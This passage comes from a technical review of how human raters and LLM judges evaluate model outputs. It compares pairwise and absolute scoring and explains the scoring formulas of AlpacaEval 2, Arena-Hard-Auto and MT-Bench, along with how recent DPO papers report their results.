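Alpha measures agreement between raters, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. If raters disagree 30% of the time when chance would produce 50%, alpha is 0.4. Comparison raised alpha from 0.66 to 0.80 for the short answers and from 0.70 to 0.78 for the recordings.

The short answers were known to be right or wrong, and raters' accuracy rose from 73% when they judged single answers to 86% when they compared pairs. But every pair contained one right and one wrong answer, which made the task easier. Under Thurstone's simplest assumptions, a rater who is right about 73% of single answers should be right about 81% of such pairs without judging either answer any better, because the second answer provides more evidence. Comparison itself may therefore account for roughly five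 of the 13 percentage points.

### Scales, reference points and side-by-side judgement

Replacing scores with comparisons gives raters a reference point, removes the numbered scale and puts the candidates side by side. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) separated some of these effects. Three crowdworkers judged each output in each of three formats, using 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences.

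The first format was an ordinary 6-point scale. In the second, magnitude estimation, raters saw a reference sentence with a fixed score and scored the new sentence in proportion to it, so a sentence twice as good received twice the score. In the third, RankME, raters used the same open-ended scores but judged the outputs of all the systems relative to one another.

The intraclass correlation for overall quality was 0.41 with the 6-point scale, 0.60 with magnitude estimation and 0.68 with RankME. For naturalness it was 0.12, 0.27 and 0.42. Most of the gain for quality therefore came from the reference sentence and the open scale rather than from comparing the systems directly. Informativeness, meaning whether a sentence included all the required information, had little room to improve and rose from 0.78 to 0.82.

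These gains depended on asking about each quality in a separate task, which mattered at least as much as having raters compare outputs. When raters judged all three qualities at once, RankME's reliability for overall quality fell to 0.10. The 6-point scale was then the most reliable format for informativeness, at 0.93 against 0.72 for RankME.

*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) found that raters were more consistent when they scored replies against a reference reply than when they used an ordinary scale or ranked the replies. Forty crowdworkers used each format to judge replies to 50 Reddit conversations. For coherence, the intraclass correlation was 0.77 for a 6-point scale, 0.80 for ranking the replies from best to worst, and 0.92 for numbers given relative to a human reply set at 100.

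In their readability results, the whole advantage of ranking came from removing differences in how harsh raters were. An intraclass correlation can measure absolute agreement, which counts a rater who always gives one point less than everyone else as disagreeing, or consistency, which ignores such constant differences. Ranking had higher absolute agreement than scoring, 0.75 to 0.59, but both had a consistency of 0.75. Every rater who ranks four replies assigns the same four ranks, so no rater can be harsher overall than another. Scoring can give the same benefit if every rater judges every system, because a harsh rater then lowers all the averages equally.

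### When most answers get the same score

Raters don't always agree more when they compare texts instead of scoring them. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had people judge five summaries of each of 100 news articles. For each task, 60 raters either scored summaries from 1 to 7 or ranked the five from best to worst. Ranking raised agreement (alpha) from 0.22 to 0.43 for coherence, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.18 for repetition.

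The distribution of scores suggests why. Coherence scores were spread out, whereas most repetition scores were 7, meaning no repetition. Raters who were given five equally unrepetitive summaries and not allowed ties had little basis for ranking them, and some told Steen and Markert that this made the ranking hard.

Steen and Markert also calculated split-half reliability, which measures whether a repeat of the study would give the systems similar results. They randomly split the judgements into halves that shared neither raters nor articles, averaged each system's judgements in each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. Over 1,000 splits, the mean correlation on coherence was 0.96 for scores and 0.98 for rankings, and on repetition it was 0.95 for scores and 0.91 for rankings. Individual judgements were noisy in both formats, but averaging many of them gave stable results for whole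 systems. A format that is much less reliable on individual answers may therefore be only slightly less reliable for comparing models over hundreds of prompts.

*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) used a similar design to study whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Three crowdworkers judged each summary, either on a 5-point scale or by best-worst scaling, in which they picked the best and worst of four summaries. The articles came from the CNN/DailyMail and XSum collections.

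| | Alpha, scores | Alpha, best-worst | Split-half, scores | Split-half, best-worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| XSum | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

On CNN/DailyMail, many summaries received a 4 or a 5, and the four systems' average scores ranged only from 3.86 to 4.02. Best-worst scaling made raters distinguish between summaries they might otherwise have scored the same. On XSum, where the averages ranged from 2.79 to 3.43, scores distinguished the systems about as reliably as best-worst scaling did.

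When scores were bunched together, ranking thus failed in one study but had its largest success in the other, probably because the equal scores were real ties only in the first. Summaries without any repetition really are tied on repetition, so forcing raters to order them adds noise. But two summaries that both get a 4 for accuracy may contain errors of different seriousness, which a rater can notice when asked to choose. A sensible pilot study would therefore allow ties and check whether raters agree when choosing between answers with equal scores.

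Tang and colleagues found that using a 10-point scale instead of a 5-point one on CNN/DailyMail helped only partly, raising alpha to 0.13 and split-half reliability to just 0.51. Asking raters how large the gap was between the best and worst summary worked better, with an alpha of 0.29 and a split-half reliability of 0.92. They also had 43 workers repeat their judgements a week later. On the 5-point scale, a worker's score for the same summary changed by 0.92 points on average, nearly six times the gap between the best and worst systems on CNN/DailyMail.

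Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had raters score two chatbot answers from 1 to 5 and then choose between them, with no option to call both equally good. The gap in helpfulness scores correlated with the strength of preference at 0.90, which is unsurprising because the same people had just given the scores. Among pairs with equal scores, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one answer. Chance must account for part of this, since three raters choosing at random would all pick the same answer a quarter of the time.

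The dataset also shows how cleaning data can inflate reliability. Agreement on the original preferences was 0.49 by a form of Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. The form used here penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The team then kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and removed pairs on which raters still disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference. Agreement rose to 0.88, but only for the pairs that people found easiest to agree on.

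### When scores and choices contradict each other

Raters can agree with each other within each format even if the two formats give different verdicts. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether the verdicts match, using 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. Thirteen crowdworkers scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and 13 others chose between the two answers or called them equal. Four people judged each item, and the analysis combined the judgements of three. Bansal and colleagues then turned the scores into verdicts by checking which answer in each pair scored higher.

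| | Choice: tie | Choice: answer 1 | Choice: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores: tie** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Scores: answer 1** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Scores: answer 2** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats produced the same verdict in only 40.6% of cases, hence the paper's headline finding that they disagree about 60% of the time. Most disagreements were mild, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner (45% of all cases). The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of cases. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

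It is less clear how much of this inconsistency comes from the format, because different people gave the scores and the choices. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's choice matched the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the table gives 63.1%, so scores agreed with choices about as often as choices agreed with each other. The format may still have some effect, because the table compares two groups of three, which should agree more often than one person and a group of three. But much of the inconsistency looks like ordinary disagreement between raters.

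The two formats were more likely to contradict each other when the answers had close scores. The average gap was 1.58 points when both formats gave the same winner and 1.28 when they gave opposite winners. Showing raters the answers side by side while still asking for scores didn't remove the problem. Verdicts based on those scores differed from verdicts based on separate scores in 58% of 500 comparisons. Results were similar when GPT-3.5-Turbo replaced the human raters. Its scores and choices matched in 42% of about 42,000 comparisons and gave opposite winners in 9%.

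Bansal and colleagues asked new groups of raters to explain their judgements of 50 pairs of responses. The instruction for one pair was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither response contained a blank. The first was a short question about who was better at peeling oranges, and the second was a long story that ended by giving away its own answer.

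People who saw a single answer checked it against the instructions. They scored the first answer 4 overall and the second 2, complaining that the second was too long and repeated the characters' names. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second. One thought it made more sense, and the other liked that it "manages to make a riddle out of it" and found the first boring. Raters seem to have focused on the instructions when scoring and on the differences between the answers when comparing.

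That explanation is plausible but rests on a few examples. Bansal and colleagues describe a different pattern in their abstract, saying that people give denser answers higher scores but favour accuracy when they compare answers. In the "peeling" example, the people who compared answers favoured the denser one.

In the last part of the study, Bansal and colleagues tested whether the format could change which trained model looks better. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and the researchers took the answer each reward model ranked highest. Human raters then judged these answers against those from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model.

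When people chose between answers, plain Alpaca had a win rate of 33.9%. Picking answers with the score-trained reward model raised this to 39.2%, and picking with the choice-trained one raised it to 45.1%. When people scored answers singly, the improvement was 5 points with the score-trained model and 4.3 points with the choice-trained one. This reversed the order of the two methods, but the 0.7-point difference is too small to mean much with 553 prompts. The disappearance of the choice-trained model's lead of about six points is a more solid result.

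A clearer reversal appeared with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and a smaller type of reward model. The score-trained version won 47.7% to 42.0% when the judge gave scores, but the choice-trained version won 47.3% to 43.9% when the judge chose between responses. GPT-3.5-Turbo had supplied the training data, so each reward model may have learned patterns specific to the format in which it was asked for judgements. For the same reason, reporting only a pairwise win rate could overstate the improvement from training on comparisons.

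### Agreement on the wrong thing

Neither pairwise judgements nor absolute scores remove a bias that most raters share. In *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) distinguish such bias from random error, using the labelling of toxic comments as an example. People differ in how bad a comment must be before they label it toxic, but these differences don't matter when they only pick the more toxic of two comments.

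Raters may treat a comment as more toxic because it mentions race or sexuality, and they can carry that prejudice into comparisons. In simulations, comparisons mostly produced more accurate labels than a majority vote on single comments. Comparisons did not remove the raters' bias, but they avoided exaggerating it, as majority votes tended to do. The simulated raters followed rules that the researchers wrote, so the results show how these errors could arise rather than how large they are among real people.

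Santhanam and Shaikh's most reliable format, in which raters scored replies against a human reply worth 100, may also have had a validity problem. Readability and coherence are different qualities, but their scores had a correlation of 0.79 in this format, compared with 0.1 on the 6-point scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that raters relied too heavily on the number 100. If so, some of the high agreement came from raters reacting to the same anchor rather than seeing the same merits in the replies.

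### Evidence from recent models

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 have people judge the same outputs of current language models using both pairwise preferences and absolute scores. *Frankentext* (2025) used both for model-written stories, but with different questions and different samples, so its agreement figures can't show which format was more reliable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 model answers, and the average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.97. The study had no pairwise version for comparison, but it shows that people's absolute scores can be reliable.

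The closest recent experiment concerns machine translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) used outputs from a 2023 competition, including some from GPT-4, and chose pairs of systems similar in quality. The same three professional translators judged each passage in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two on a 5-point scale with a tie in the middle. Song and colleagues used a formula to turn the marked errors into scores, and compared the three methods by whether the translators agreed on the winner.

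| | Errors marked singly | Errors marked side by side | Simple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Alpha, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Choosing the better of two translations was barely more reliable than marking errors in one translation at a time, though it cost about a third less. Reliability improved most when translators marked errors in two translations side by side. One reason is that translators often marked an error in one translation and missed the same error in another. For Chinese to English, their consistency in marking shared errors rose from 27% to 68% when they saw the two translations together. It also rose from 27% to 47% for pairs of systems they had not seen side by side, which suggests that making comparisons changed how they judged translations in general.

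## How the automatic metrics are computed

Papers on preference learning usually report a score from an automatic benchmark, commonly AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard-Auto or MT-Bench. In all three, a model answers a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge assesses the answers. The benchmarks convert the judge's verdicts into scores differently, so a 40 on AlpacaEval 2 doesn't mean the same thing as a 40 on Arena-Hard-Auto.

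### AlpacaEval 2

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, mostly simple English instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into the public demo of the Alpaca chatbot. The baseline is the November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge.

The judge receives the two answers in random order and returns a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. It has no separate verdict for a tie because it can return a probability near 0.5. The raw win rate is the average probability, so verdicts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on three prompts would give 56.7%. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself. Over 805 prompts, the random order stops position bias from consistently helping one side, though it doesn't remove the bias from any single verdict.

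AlpacaEval's developers at first did not correct for length and style because the human raters in their data had shown similar biases. This became a problem once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard, because model developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that changing the prompt was enough to shift the score. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3% when they told it to answer in as much detail as possible and 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

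### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. With a fixed baseline, it simplifies to

$$P(\text{model wins on prompt } x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

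where σ is the logistic function.

The model term θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the length term, Δₓ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh keeps Δₓ/*s* between −1 and 1, so each further paragraph makes less difference than the one before. The coefficient φ measures how much the judge's verdicts on this model depend on length. In the instruction term, γₓ is how hard the prompt is for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly that difficulty affects the model's chances of winning.

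The difficulties γₓ come from a joint regression on more than 120 models, with ψ set to 1. The other three numbers come from a separate regression for each model that reuses those difficulties, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' published scores.

The last step is to set the length term to zero and average over all the prompts:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sigma(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x)$$

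Suppose the regression gives a model θ = −0.4, φ = 0.9 and ψ = 1, and the length differences have a standard deviation of 600 characters. Three of its prompts might look like this:

| Prompt | Difficulty for baseline (γ) | Length difference | Length term | Predicted win probability | With length term removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +600 | 0.69 | 68.7% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 0 | +1,200 | 0.87 | 61.5% | 40.1% |
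| 3 | −0.5 | −300 | −0.42 | 21.2% | 28.9% |
| Average | | | | 50.4% | 40.5% |

The model seems to match the baseline until the correction removes the benefit of its longer answers. On the third prompt, its answer was shorter than the baseline's, so the correction raises its chance of winning.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking six models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. The results for four of them were:

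| Model | Win rate (%) | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Raw | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
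| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Length-controlled | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

The standard deviation of the win rate across the three instructions, divided by the win rate, fell from 25% to 10%. The improvement varied between models. The gap between concise and detailed answers shrank from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo and almost disappeared for Mixtral, but it only fell from 15 points to 12 for Claude 2.1. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly in points, though it shrank relative to the win rate. Even a perfect correction might not make the win rates equal across instructions, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

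Length control also changed the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers of 1,140 characters on average, against 2,049 for the baseline. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it climbed 20 places. A system built on the much smaller Mistral model, which used DPO and picked the best of 16 answers, averaged 2,616 characters. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, which left it about level with GPT-4 after a raw lead of 19 points.

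The two rates can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model beats the baseline. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the official AlpacaEval 2 pipeline on several small open models before training them further. Gemma-3-4B-IT had a raw win rate of 55.0% and a controlled rate of 39.0%. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct the rates were 16.7% and 4.8%. For Mistral-7B-Instruct they were nearly equal, at 13.0% and 13.7%.

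### When a model's answers are all long

The correction can separate quality from length only if the model's answers vary in length relative to the baseline's. If a model always writes longer answers than the baseline, there is no evidence of how its shorter answers would do. This requirement is an example of positivity, the assumption in causal inference that the data include cases both with and without the treatment under study. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether this assumption holds.

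If every answer is at least three standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh in the formula is very close to 1 on every prompt, and the verdicts determine only the sum θ + φ. Suppose the raw win rate is 50% and we ignore prompt difficulty, so the sum is 0. The model could be as good as the baseline, with length having no effect (θ = 0, φ = 0), or it could be worse but gain from its length (θ = −1, φ = 1). Both explanations fit the verdicts equally well, but the controlled win rate is 50% under the first and 27% under the second.

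The regression also includes a small penalty on φ, which favours explanations in which length matters less. In the example, this pushes the estimate towards 50%, so a model with uniformly long answers may keep much of its advantage.

Dubois and colleagues added the penalty to counter a different way of gaming the metric. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Most of the answers were now useless, and the raw win rate was 3.7%. Without the penalty, the regression attributed the losses to the answers' shortness and gave a controlled rate of 25.9%. The penalty reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. The same trick gained 41 points under a simpler method that averages the win rates on longer and shorter answers. Dividing the win rate by a function of length limited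 the gain to under 4 points, but this method did slightly worse on their other tests.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that the positivity problem affected one of their results. After they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate answers from a stronger model, its answers were 1,883 characters longer on average, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 7.0 points. The best version of the model trained this way gained only 2.5 points on MixEval-Hard, a test of questions with known answers. The method that did best on MixEval-Hard gained 7.7 points there but only 5.1 on AlpacaEval 2.

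This evidence is suggestive but far from proof. On a later edition of MixEval-Hard, the imitation-trained model gained 5.1 points, close to the best method's 6.0, so the discrepancy nearly disappears. The model may also have picked up a style that the judge liked for reasons other than length. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say only that the assumption may have failed, and they suggest asking such a model for some shorter answers so that the regression has data to use. Until this is routine, a length-controlled win rate is easier to trust when the paper also reports the distribution of answer lengths.

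### Arena-Hard-Auto

Arena-Hard-Auto takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Many of these prompts are greetings or easy questions that nearly every model answers well, so Li, Chiang and colleagues built an automatic filter to find harder ones (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024).

Li and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, conversations with several turns and anything not in English. They used software to group the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A request to count the faces in every frame of a video earned all seven points, while "Yo, what up my brother"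 earned none. Li and colleagues dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics, 500 prompts in all. They acknowledge that the qualities favour technical work, so a model's score is a poor measure of how well it handles casual conversation or gives advice.

The original baseline is GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the default judge is GPT-4 Turbo. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the two models' answers, A and B, and picks one of five labels: A is much better, A is slightly better, they are about equal, B is slightly better, or B is much better. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, so each model receives 1,000 verdicts. If the judge slightly prefers whichever answer comes first, the two verdicts count as one win and one loss.

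In Arena-Hard's scoring, a verdict of "much better" is a strong win, worth three ordinary wins. A verdict of "slightly better" is a slight win, worth one, and each model gets half a win when the judge calls them about equal. These weights keep some of the information about the strength of preferences that an ordinary win rate discards, but they can also change which model wins. Suppose 100 verdicts on a model consist of 10 strong wins, 40 slight wins, 10 ties, 10 slight losses and 30 strong losses. Its ordinary win rate is 55%. With Arena-Hard's weights, it gets 30 + 40 + 5 = 75 of 180 points, or 41.7%. If the five labels were equally spaced from 0 to 100, its average score would be 47.5.

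Li and colleagues chose the heavier weight to penalize models more for large losses. This is sensible if the judge uses the strongest labels only for serious failures, but the weight of three is a convention. Two judges that picked the same winners would also produce different scores if one used strong labels more freely.

Li and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry model to the weighted verdicts. Because every model is compared only with the baseline, this step on its own just reproduces each model's weighted win rate. However, it makes it easy to add other influences on the verdict, such as style. Li and colleagues also recompute the scores on 100 random resamples of the verdicts to get confidence intervals.

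### Style control

Judges can favour formatting as well as length. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced style control on its leaderboard of human votes, and Li and colleagues adapted it for Arena-Hard-Auto. They add four features to the Bradley–Terry formula: length, and the density of headings, bold text and lists. With β for a model's strength,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} c_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}$$

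where *f* is the amount of a feature in each answer and *c* is its effect on the verdict. The style-controlled score uses only the strengths β, as if the two answers had the same style. Length had the largest effect of the four.

Dividing by the sum expresses the difference in length as a fraction of the two answers' combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) gives 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 20 and 40. AlpacaEval's formula would treat these gaps as equal.

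More importantly, style control estimates one set of effects for all models, while AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each. If one model always writes long answers, style control can still estimate the effect of length from the other models' answers. This makes it less vulnerable to the positivity problem, but it assumes the judge rewards length equally whichever model wrote the answer. If extra length is useful detail from one model and padding from another, a single coefficient will be wrong for both. A model's style-controlled score can also change when other models are added to or removed from the regression, which AlpacaEval avoids by using separate regressions.

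Li and colleagues tested style control by giving models instructions that changed how they wrote. The scores for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct were:

| Instruction | Ordinary score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| As much formatting as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| No formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking Llama for detail raised its score by nine points before style control and lowered it by two after. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and with style control all three models scored highest when given no special instruction. Asking Llama for heavy formatting made no difference before style control but lowered its score by almost seven points after. Either the instruction made the content worse or the regression overcorrected.

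Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't game the controlled scores by changing length or formatting. Their results support this for the four simple instructions they tested. Training a model directly to raise its controlled score would be a harder test, because the model could exploit features of style that the score doesn't control for.

### Version 2.0

The current version, Arena-Hard v2.0, has new prompts and a stronger baseline. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) describes the v2.0 hard split as 253 coding and 247 mathematics prompts, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the baseline. The five labels, the two orders and the weights are unchanged.

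The documentation gives Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official judge configuration and offers GPT-4.1 to people who use OpenAI's service, but GPT-4.1 is the default in the code that Yorke ran. Two researchers who follow the defaults could therefore report scores from different judges.

With GPT-4.1 as judge and style control on, Yorke obtained 48.0% for GPT-4.1 mini, close to the published 48.6%. Switching the judge to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed an equally spaced version of the score by only 0.2 points, while switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered it by 4.0. Individual verdicts changed much more often than these averages suggest.

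### MT-Bench

MT-Bench is the best-known of these benchmarks to use absolute scores. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scores each of the model's answers from 1 to 10, and the model's result is the mean of its 160 scores. Zheng and colleagues also used MT-Bench for pairwise judgements, but papers usually report the absolute scores.

This is the simplest of the three calculations. It uses no baseline that could become outdated, and position bias can't arise because there is no second answer. Ties need no special treatment because two models can have the same mean. A result of 7.5 depends on how generously the judge marks, although it seems to show how good a model is.

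The scale has a maximum, however, and the marks of strong models cluster near it. A judge that already gives good answers a 9 has only one point left for better ones. Suppose 20 models have mean marks evenly spaced between 8 and 9, and each model's marks have a standard deviation of 1.5. With 160 independent marks per model, the 95% confidence interval around each mean extends about 0.23 points in both directions. Two models' intervals then overlap unless their means differ by almost half a point, and only about a third of the pairs differ by that much.

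Li and colleagues measured separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, on 20 leading models of early 2024. It was 22.6% for MT-Bench (43 of 190 pairs), 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 87.4% for Arena-Hard-Auto. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) gives the same three percentages. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) also describes MT-Bench as poor at distinguishing between preference-learning methods, which often produce models of similar quality.

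Absolute scoring is not the only possible reason for the difference, because MT-Bench also has far fewer questions than the other two, and they may be easier. With 1,000 marks instead of 160, its confidence intervals would be about 2.5 times narrower. But another result from Li and colleagues suggests that the format did contribute. They had GPT-4 Turbo judge pairs of answers to 250 prompts drawn at random from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Separability was 75.6%, even though nobody had selected the prompts for difficulty.

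A benchmark with high separability can still rank models poorly. The ranking from those 250 prompts had a correlation of only 0.46 with the ranking from human votes. MT-Bench's ranking had a correlation of about 0.90, although MT-Bench couldn't confidently separate most neighbouring models.

Absolute scores can also come from a reward model instead of a prompted judge. Arena, which now runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, offers an automatic metric called AutoEval. It uses a reward model, trained on millions of pairwise votes from Arena's users, to score one answer at a time. The scores aren't limited to ten whole numbers, so crowding may be less of a problem.

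### What a benchmark's name covers

Papers sometimes keep a benchmark's name after changing part of it. Zhao and colleagues ran AlpacaEval 2 with its usual judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and again with Llama-3-70B. The same DPO-trained model had a length-controlled win rate of 41.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and 57.8% with Llama, so it beat the baseline only with Llama as the judge. They named the judge above each set of results, so readers can tell them apart.

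Changing the judge may change win rates without changing how models rank. Dubois and colleagues compared five models using GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, and all three judges ranked the models in the same order. But the win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 ranged from 20.5% to 34.3%, depending on the judge. A paper that uses a different judge can therefore still compare models with each other, but its win rates shouldn't be compared with those on a public leaderboard.

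The last two rows of the table apply that standard. A paper can use a benchmark's plain name if its score is comparable with others reported under the same name and stated options. A change that makes the score not comparable needs an explicit label, such as "AlpacaEval 2 prompts, judged by Llama-3-70B". For all three benchmarks, a paper should also state any special instructions it gave the evaluated model, since just asking for detail can add several points.

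| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 instructions, chosen to represent use of the Alpaca demo | 500 from Chatbot Arena; 500 coding and mathematics prompts in the hard split of version 2.0 | 80 questions with two turns each |
| Baseline | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314; o3-mini in the hard split of version 2.0 | None |
| Default judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo; Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 in version 2.0 | GPT-4 |
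| Verdict | Probability that the model's answer is better | One of five labels | Mark from 1 to 10 |
| Order of answers | Random | Both orders | Only one answer shown |
| Ties | No separate verdict | Half a win | Equal marks allowed |
| Aggregation | Average probability, or regression with the length term removed | Weighted wins in a Bradley–Terry model, with or without style control | Mean of 160 marks |
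| May vary under the plain name, if stated | Raw or length-controlled rate | Version, style control, and the choice between version 2.0's two listed judges | Results for each turn as well as the overall mean |
| Needs an explicit label | Different prompts, baseline or judge | Different prompts, baseline or weights, or an unlisted judge | Different questions, judge or scale, or pairwise judgements |

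## What recent preference-learning papers report

Papers usually report a new preference-learning method as a row of benchmark scores. The strength of this evidence depends on who judged the answers, what the baseline was and how many times the researchers trained the model, and papers differ widely on all three.

Five papers from 2026 show how reporting can differ. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues) and *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues) each propose a new variant of DPO. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues) re-implements an existing method that trains in several rounds. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, not the Li behind Arena-Hard-Auto) compares 20 versions of DPO. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues) varies the settings of ordinary DPO. The five are a convenience sample, so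 they don't show how common each reporting practice is.

| Paper | Main metrics | Judge | Baseline | Training runs per setting | Uncertainty reported | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2 (raw and length-controlled), MT-Bench | GPT-4 Turbo; GPT-4 for MT-Bench | GPT-4 Turbo; none for MT-Bench | One result per setting | None | None |
| Imai and colleagues | Raw and length-controlled win rates on 425 prompts per dataset; preference margin | GPT-4 Turbo | The fine-tuned model before preference learning | Not stated in the main text | Significance tests for the raw win rate | None |
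| Tsai and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2 prompts, raw and length-controlled | GPT-4o | GPT-4o and GPT-4-0613 | One | Standard error of the raw win rate | None |
| Mahadik and colleagues | Four chat benchmarks, seven tests with known answers, validation loss | Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, separately | Depends on the benchmark | One | Effect of changing the mix of benchmarks, but not of retraining | None |
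| Li | Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | None (exact match) | Ordinary DPO | Five for each of the 20 versions | Standard deviations and corrected significance tests | None |

None of the five papers used human judges to evaluate the trained models' answers. Two also use a benchmark's name for a non-standard measurement that needs an explicit label. Imai and colleagues report an "AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate", but their prompts come from their own datasets and their baseline is their own fine-tuned model. Mahadik and colleagues report a pairwise win rate for MT-Bench instead of the usual average score out of 10.

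### Metrics that need no judge

Several common metrics need only a set of held-out preference pairs and the probabilities that the model gives to the answers in them. The reward margin of a pair is the gap between DPO's implicit rewards for its two answers, each of which is β times a log-ratio of probabilities:

$$m = \hat r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - \hat r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})$$

Preference accuracy, also called ranking or reward accuracy, is the share of pairs for which *m* is above zero. Papers also report the average of *m* and the validation loss, which is the average of −log σ(*m*).

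Accuracy, average margin and validation loss can rank models differently. Suppose one model has margins of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 on three pairs, and another has margins of 3, −0.1 and −0.1. The first model orders more pairs correctly (two against one), but the second has a larger average margin (0.93 against 0.07) and a lower validation loss (0.51 against 0.66), entirely because of its first pair.

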